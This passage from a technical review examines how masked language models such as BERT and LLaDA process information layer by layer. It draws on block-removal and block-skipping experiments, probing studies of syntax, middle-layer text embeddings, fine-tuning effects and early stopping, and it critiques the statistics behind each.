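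But they tested only visible words, which would stay readable even if the extra blocks did nothing. At a masked position, running a block twice might push the state too far towards one candidate or bring in the wrong context. Only a test on masked words would show whether the model still predicts well.

Kao and colleagues then trained the extended models on practical tasks. The best gains were about one F1 point on SQuAD 2.0, a test of reading comprehension, and 0.6 percentage points on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Results on film reviews hardly improved. In BERT, each copied block could develop its own weights during this training, so the extended model had more trainable weights than the original. They also tried many depths, and the best of many attempts tends to look better partly by chance. The gains are therefore weak evidence that repeating a block's original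 computation is useful.

### Removing blocks from LLaDA

The most detailed recent removal experiments on a masked model use the diffusion model LLaDA-8B. Zhong and colleagues had it answer ten grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K test. The model wrote up to 128 tokens in 64 steps, or about two per step.

The direct readout became more accurate with depth at both masked and visible positions, and was more accurate at visible ones. Zhong and colleagues also counted how often each layer changed a wrong prediction to a right one, and the reverse, taking the model's final text as correct. In the later layers, corrections outnumbered new errors by a growing margin. These layers therefore improve predictions overall, but the counts don't show what would happen without them.

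For that, Zhong and colleagues removed blocks by passing the state through unchanged. The intact model solved seven of the ten problems. The last column gives the accuracy that would result if every removed block reduced the success rate by the same proportion as a single removal does on average:

| Consecutive blocks removed | Average accuracy | Expected from single removals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
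| 1 | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| 2 | 48.8% | 53% |
| 4 | 28.8% | 40% |
| 8 | Collapse | 23% |

Most blocks can thus be removed one at a time with little harm on these problems, but removing neighbouring blocks together does more damage than the single removals would suggest. The next block may be able to partly compensate for one missing update but not for several. Neighbouring blocks may also do similar work, so that one can compensate when the other is removed.

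The location of the removed blocks also matters. Removing blocks 1 to 4 reduced accuracy to zero, removing blocks 15 to 18 left 30%, and removing blocks 29 to 32 left 10%. The test had only ten problems, so the two-answer difference between the middle and late blocks could easily be chance. The fall from seven correct answers to none after removing the early blocks is much clearer.

Zhong and colleagues also removed only the attention step or only the feed-forward network from each block. Both kinds of sublayer contributed throughout the model, but removing the first attention step did far more damage than most other removals. This fits the fact that a masked position cannot receive any context before that step. Later attention steps could bring in the same information, but they may fail to do so because they were trained on states that already contained some context.

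These experiments measure whole answers rather than single masked words, and small errors can accumulate in a long answer. If every token had to be right and each had an independent 99% chance of being right, only about 28% of 128-token answers would be correct. Real answers can still be correct with some changes in wording, but removing part of the model could barely affect single-token accuracy and still make many answers wrong. The percentages therefore can't be compared with gains in APT.

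### Skipping separate blocks

More of LLaDA's blocks can be skipped if no two of them are adjacent. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the states were before and after each block, then skipped the blocks that changed them least, but never two adjacent ones.

LLaDA scored 79% on GSM8K with all 32 blocks and 74% with either six or eight skipped, under a rule against skipping neighbouring blocks. When Goel and colleagues dropped this rule, the model kept only 40% of its original score with eight blocks skipped, less than the 62% it kept when eight were skipped at random. On HumanEval, a programming test, it kept 60% of its score with the rule and 8% without it.

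Skipping neighbouring blocks was not always a problem, however. With six blocks skipped, the GSM8K score was about the same with and without the rule. The scores are also somewhat noisy, since LLaDA did slightly better with seven blocks skipped than with none.

These results can be reconciled with Zhong and colleagues' finding that removing four blocks eliminated more than half of the accuracy, because the two studies chose blocks differently. Zhong and colleagues removed consecutive blocks throughout the model, including the important first ones. Goel and colleagues removed blocks that changed the state little, mostly from the first 40% to 60% of the network. This rule should spare block 1, where Zhong and colleagues found an unusually large change. The claims that early blocks are redundant and that they are essential can therefore both be partly true, because the model can do without some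 early blocks but not a whole run of them.

Goel and colleagues ran the same test on two other models. These are the GSM8K scores:

| Blocks skipped | LLaDA | Dream | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 80% | 62% |
| 2 | 75% | 73% | 51% |
| 4 | 74% | 14% | 26% |
| 6 | 74% | 3% | 4% |

Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, which predicts the next word, and then learned to fill in masked text. Its states still changed from layer to layer much as Qwen2.5's did, and it performed about as badly when blocks were skipped. A version of Dream without instruction training did better, scoring 50% with four blocks skipped. Goel and colleagues conclude that training on masked text from the start creates redundancy in the early layers.

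That conclusion is based on a single model. LLaDA also differs from Qwen2.5 in its training data and number of blocks, so the type of training may not be the cause. BERT also learned from masked text from the start, but it has fewer blocks, and usually only a small share of its input is masked. Applying the same rule to BERT-base and measuring APT would show whether BERT-base has the same redundancy.

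### Contributions that change between steps

A diffusion model runs all its blocks again at every step, so a block's contribution may depend on how much text is already in place. *Steering Without Breaking* tracked features in the hidden states that correspond to the topic or sentiment of a text. In the small model MDLM, the topic features had undergone half of their change after 2% of the steps, and the sentiment features after 23%. The researchers then altered these features during generation, and got a better balance between control and text quality when they concentrated the changes in the steps where a feature was forming than when they made the same change at every step. This is causal evidence that the features affect the generated text, and that their effect depends on the step.

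A layer-by-layer readout can also be useful without showing what caused a prediction. In *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) masked digits in 2,000 worked arithmetic solutions and read predictions for the final answer from the last half of LLaDA's and Dream's layers. They counted how many consecutive layers, ending with the last, had the same top prediction, and measured how far that prediction's probability had fallen from its peak over those layers.

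In Dream, the number of layers that agreed on a prediction and the fall in its probability both helped to identify errors among predictions with a final probability between 60% and 90%. When only the last two layers agreed, 14.2% of the predictions were wrong if the probability had hardly fallen and 46.4% if it had fallen most. When at least nine layers agreed, the error rates were 1.8% and 6.9%. He et al. used these two measures, together with a limit on uncertainty in the preceding text, to decide which tokens a model could safely fill in at once. Their methods ran 2.4 to 6.1 times as fast as the models' default settings, with similar or better accuracy in most tests.

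The limit on uncertainty is necessary because a stable prediction can still be premature. In one problem, the model filled in a total of $1,330 before it had completed the calculation. When it had to fill in the answer last, it gave the correct total of $1,430. Across the test problems, delaying the answer raised accuracy from 57.0% to 62.3%. Also making the model fill in the numbers in a calculation before its result raised accuracy to 72.0%. The blocks were the same in every case, so the improvement came entirely from their input text.

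## Prediction accuracy, linguistic probes and task accuracy by layer

In BERT-6 and BERT-base, overall accuracy on masked words is highest at the last layer. Grammatical structure, however, is often easiest to extract from the middle layers, which can also give better representations of whole texts. This difference matters when choosing a layer, because most practical applications of BERT use its hidden states to sort, search or label texts rather than to predict masked words.

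### How probes credit layers

A linguistic probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover a label, such as a word's part of speech, from a frozen model's hidden states. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used eight probing tasks on BERT, including parts of speech, phrases, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe received only the hidden states of the expressions it had to label. When classifying whether "she" and "the doctor" were the same person, for example, it could use information from the rest of the sentence only if BERT had encoded that information in the states of those two expressions.

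Tenney and colleagues credited layers in two ways. In the first, the probe received a weighted sum of the states from all layers and learned the weights $s^{\ell}$ along with the task:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{\ell}\, h_i^{\ell}, \qquad \text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s^{\ell}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, and $\gamma$ is a learned scale. A high centre of gravity means the probe relied mainly on later layers.

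For the second measure, the expected layer, Tenney and colleagues trained a separate probe for each depth, which could use that layer and every layer below it. They calculated the expected layer from the gains in score as layers were added. Aoyama and Schneider later used the same measure for masked words, but they read each layer on its own. In Tenney and colleagues' version, a probe at layer 20 can still use layer 5, so its score should hardly fall if BERT discards information between the two. Their expected layer therefore shows at what depth information becomes available, but is a poor guide to which single layer represents it best. It also leaves out whatever the probe gets right at layer 0, which for parts of speech is 89% of the labels.

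Going up through the layers of BERT-large, information about parts of speech appeared first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base had the same general order. Traditional language software handled these tasks in much the same order. Information about syntax tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over most of the network.

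The two methods give the same order but different locations. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. Harder examples may need much later layers.

Individual sentences can also depart from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation (the sports team) only after identifying it as the thing that was "smoked". The semantic role helped to determine the simpler label, which could not happen in a strict pipeline, where simpler labels are settled first.

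BERT saw every word in these tests, so the results describe unmasked words. Aoyama and Schneider's finding that BERT-base predicts a masked word's part of speech before the word itself is broadly consistent with these results, but the two curves measure different things. Tenney and colleagues also warn that a probe can miss a pattern that is present, and that finding a pattern doesn't show how BERT uses it.

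### How syntactic structure develops

Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, examined how BERT assembles a sentence's structure. Their probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes the distance between two words' states match the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree:

$$\lVert B\,m_i - B\,m_j \rVert \approx \Delta_{ij}$$

Here $m_i$ is a weighted sum of word $i$'s states up to a given layer. In "The concert caused a major stir", "the" is two steps from "caused" because it attaches to "concert", which attaches to "caused".

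The analysis used 50,000 single-clause sentences. In both sizes of BERT, links inside a phrase, such as the one between "a" and "stir", had a lower expected layer than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. BERT therefore seems to build small phrases first and connect them into a clause later. In GPT-2, both kinds of link developed at about the same depth.

Accuracy on the whole tree levelled off around the middle layers. Earlier studies had found a decline in later layers, and Someya and colleagues attribute the lack of one here to their use of weighted sums, which keep the earlier layers available. Because of this, their curve can't show whether the last layer alone is a worse source of syntax than the middle layers.

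One experiment by Someya and colleagues connects the timing of syntax to masked-word prediction. BERT should assign a higher probability to "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" than to the same sentence with "avoids". They scored each sentence by masking each token in turn and combining the probabilities of the correct tokens. The grammatical version scored higher in 984 of 1,000 pairs with BERT-base and in 983 with BERT-large.

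The links to the main verb tended to form earlier than in successful cases when BERT-base failed, and later when BERT-large failed. Someya and colleagues suggest that there is an optimal time for connecting the clause. But they had only 16 failures for one model and 17 for the other, and their error bars show the variation from retraining the probe, not from the choice of sentences. With so few failures, the opposite results for the two models could easily be due to chance.

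The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) compared four sentence patterns, including "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top", in 800 sentences from fiction. In the state of the special token that BERT places at the start of its input, the four patterns formed the most clearly separated groups at layer 4 of BERT-base, but a linear classifier could tell them apart with over 90% accuracy at every layer from 2 to 12.

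Their result for layer 1 is less convincing. Accuracy there was close to 25%, the level of random guessing, even for a classifier that read the state of the object. In one of the four patterns, the object is always "way". A classifier that recognised only this word and guessed among the other patterns would score

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = 50\%$$

The lower score suggests a problem with the test, so the sudden rise at layer 2 may not be real. Liu and Wu also wrongly describe BERT as trained on next-token prediction.

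The broader evidence still favours the middle layers for syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models. Among the 56 probing studies that reported where syntactic information was strongest, the most common location was the middle layers. However, BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of all results in the review, and researchers differ on where the middle ends. Graichen and colleagues describe a gradual, overlapping change with depth rather than separate modules.

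They also found that probes recovered the target syntactic information in 85% of 147 studies, with no substantial differences between types of syntax. The models' actual performance, however, varied clearly from one type to another. A successful probe is therefore a poor guide to how well a model uses the information.

Findings on meaning are more mixed. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses geometric methods and partly confirms that large language models encode syntax in earlier layers than semantics. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a peak in information about the meanings of individual words around layers 6 to 8 of the 32-layer Llama-2, but adds that later layers are typically more informative in encoder models such as BERT.

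### Middle layers as text embeddings

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, which makes it easy to compare or group passages. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested embeddings from every layer of several models, including BERT and the next-word models Pythia and Llama3, on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle.

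Counting the tasks in which a middle layer outperforms the last exaggerates the middle layers' advantage, because many layers are compared with one. If all 12 blocks of BERT-base gave equally good embeddings and their scores differed only by chance, one of the first 11 would still score highest in 11 out of 12 tasks (92%). The average scores over all 32 tasks are better evidence, because random differences mostly cancel out.

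Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the task the model was trained on. This is plausible for BERT, whose last layer has to supply the information the prediction head uses to pick one exact token. For grouping texts by topic, the difference between "biologist" and "chemist" may matter less than the fact that both are scientists. In its survey of earlier layer-by-layer studies, *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) also notes that semantic signals aren't always strongest at the final layer.

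The advantage of the middle layers may be weaker in BERT than in next-word models. Skean and colleagues measured how varied the token states within a passage are. If $Z$ contains one state per row and $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^{\top}$, the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The entropy is zero if all the states point in the same direction, and $\log n$ if $n$ states of equal length are all at right angles to each other. Pythia's entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, while BERT's stayed high throughout. Skean and colleagues suggest that BERT needs to discard less information because it can attend to the whole text at once.

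Image models also show that masked training doesn't always make the middle layers the most accurate. In BEiT and MAE, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, classification accuracy kept rising towards the final layers. In AIM, which learns to predict the next part of an image, accuracy was highest in the middle layers.

### How fine-tuning changes the layers

Fine-tuning means training a model further on labelled examples of a particular task. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) studied BERT after fine-tuning on three question-answering datasets. One question was "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", and the answer was "detention". The researchers reduced the hidden states to two dimensions and plotted them layer by layer.

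In the early layers, words about schools formed one group and countries formed another. Later, "detention" joined "schools" and the countries that use this punishment. The question then moved close to the sentence that contained the answer, and in the last layers "detention" separated from the other words. Van Aken and colleagues saw these four phases in all three datasets, but the phases were often absent when the model had little confidence in its answer. Plots of selected examples are suggestive at best, since two dimensions can leave out most of the information in a state.

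They also trained probes on individual layers. Recognising types of names came first, coreference and relations between entities peaked later, and identifying the sentences relevant to a question came last. Fine-tuning BERT-base barely changed its results on names, coreference and relations. But BERT-large's last layers, which did well on names and coreference without fine-tuning, became worse at both after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. How useful the last layer is for other tasks therefore depends partly on the task it was last trained for.

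### Classification accuracy by block in BERT-6

Tzach and colleagues measured task accuracy at every block of BERT-6. They used FewRel, which has 64 labels for relations between entities, and DBpedia, which sorts texts into 14 categories. They first fine-tuned the whole model, then cut it after each block and trained a new output layer on the frozen blocks before the cut. The scores for block 1 therefore describe the fine-tuned block, not the pre-trained one.

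On the full DBpedia set, with 40,000 training texts per label, accuracy was about 0.99 and the difference between blocks 1 and 6 was only 0.01. To make the differences visible, they cut the set to 100 training texts per label:

| Block | FewRel accuracy | FewRel signal-to-noise | Reduced DBpedia accuracy | Reduced DBpedia signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.46 | 0.828 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 2.38 | 0.927 | 2.03 |
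| 3 | 0.59 | 2.97 | 0.947 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 4.05 | 0.970 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 6.01 | 0.978 | 4.44 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 7.63 | 0.979 | 6.86 |

The signal-to-noise ratio compares support for the right label with support for wrong ones. Tzach and colleagues took each of a block's 768 output numbers in turn, silenced the others, and recorded the average score it gave every label for inputs of every type. They kept only the strong scores. If a single number strongly supports the right label for $D$ input types on average, and produces $n$ strong scores that count as noise, then for $N$ labels

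$$\text{signal} = \frac{768\,D}{N}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{768\,n}{N^2}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{N D}{n}$$

For FewRel, this means that about 42 of the numbers in block 1 support the right label and 28 support any given wrong one. In block 6, the figures are 18 and 2.3, so support falls proportionally much more for wrong labels than for the right one.

Tzach and colleagues call the rising ratio the mechanism that underlies fine-tuning. The ratio usefully describes how the labels become easier to separate, but it comes from the same trained output layer as the accuracy, so it doesn't identify a separate cause of the accuracy.

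Their results for attention heads also complicate the account. Applying the same formula to their averages gives ratios of about 230 at block 4, 206 at block 5 and 224 at block 6, while accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.64, so at the level of heads, accuracy can evidently improve without a better ratio. The results for individual labels support the account somewhat more strongly, since the model classified a label more accurately when more of the heads in block 6 supported it.

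It is unclear which pre-trained model produced the results in the table. According to the captions, it was trained on all of Wikipedia, but the appendix lists 90,000 or 40,000 paragraphs for FewRel and 90,000 for DBpedia. The appendix is more likely to be right because it also lists the settings for these small models. If the captions are right, the classification results and the curve of mean APT come from different models.

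### Token accuracy and classification

Tzach and colleagues also tested whether FewRel sentences made of predictable tokens are easier to classify. They grouped the sentences by the average APT of their tokens and found that the share classified correctly was about the same in every group. The share was also about the same across groups when they sorted the sentences by how common their tokens were.

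They suggest that a sentence keeps its meaning because the model mostly confuses tokens with close substitutes. A simpler explanation is that the model doesn't have to guess any words when it classifies a sentence. APT measures how well the model can infer a missing token. "Biologist" has a low APT because "chemist" or "botanist" would often fit the same gap, but when the word is visible, it gives the classifier a very specific clue.

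Across the six blocks, though, mean APT and classification accuracy rise together, with a correlation of 0.98 for FewRel and 0.93 for the reduced DBpedia set. Any two quantities that rise steadily with depth will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other. The block number alone has a correlation of 0.95 with FewRel accuracy.

Depth could easily improve masked-token prediction and classification independently. Each block adds another round of attention and computation, which can help with both. In both cases, training also placed the output layer on top of the last block, so it directly optimized that block's states to be easy for the output layer to use.

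The gains from individual blocks match less well across the three measures than the overall curves do. Block 2 brings the largest gain on all three, but block 5, which brings the second-largest gain in mean APT, adds less than one percentage point on DBpedia. On the full DBpedia set, a model with no pre-training came within 0.01 of the pre-trained one, so a model with enough labelled examples can classify these texts very well without learning to predict masked words.

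Pre-training helps when labelled data is scarce, and Tzach and colleagues report that its advantage grows with the amount of pre-training text. This is closer to causal evidence because the researchers vary the pre-training themselves, but more text can improve a model in many ways at once. A more direct test would add a second prediction head at block 3 during pre-training to raise masked-word accuracy there, then check whether block 3 also became better for classification.

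### Stopping before the last block

If a middle layer has already settled on a word, the model could save time by skipping the remaining blocks. In the early-stopping test that Yom Din and colleagues ran on BERT-large, with one masked token per sentence, the lead of the best candidate's probability $p_1$ over the runner-up's $p_2$ had to satisfy

$$p_1 - p_2 > 0.9\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-4i/N}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position, $N$ is the average input length and $\lambda$ controls how large a lead the rule requires. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the best candidate must lead by about 82 percentage points near the start of a sentence and 72 near the end.

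At 95% agreement with the full model, the mapped readout saved 4.8 blocks and the direct readout 3.5, a difference of 5.4% of the layers. This is small compared with the mapped readout's advantage in the early layers, probably because most of the savings come from late layers, where the direct readout also works fairly well.

The saving of 4.8 blocks is an average, which could mean that every token stops around layer 19, or that a quarter of them stop at layer 5 while the rest use the whole network. Choosing the stopping layer separately for each token worked better than using one fixed layer, so tokens evidently differ in how many blocks they need.

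When a token stops early, later blocks would rarely change its top prediction, but that prediction may still be wrong. The rule can also fail to stop a token whose top prediction no longer changes. For example, if "september" leads "november" by a small margin from layer 15 onwards, the model keeps processing the token because the lead is too small.

The savings would probably be smaller for a text with many masked tokens. A masked token that needs all 24 blocks also needs up-to-date states for the visible words around it, so one difficult token can keep most of the computation running after the other predictions are finished.
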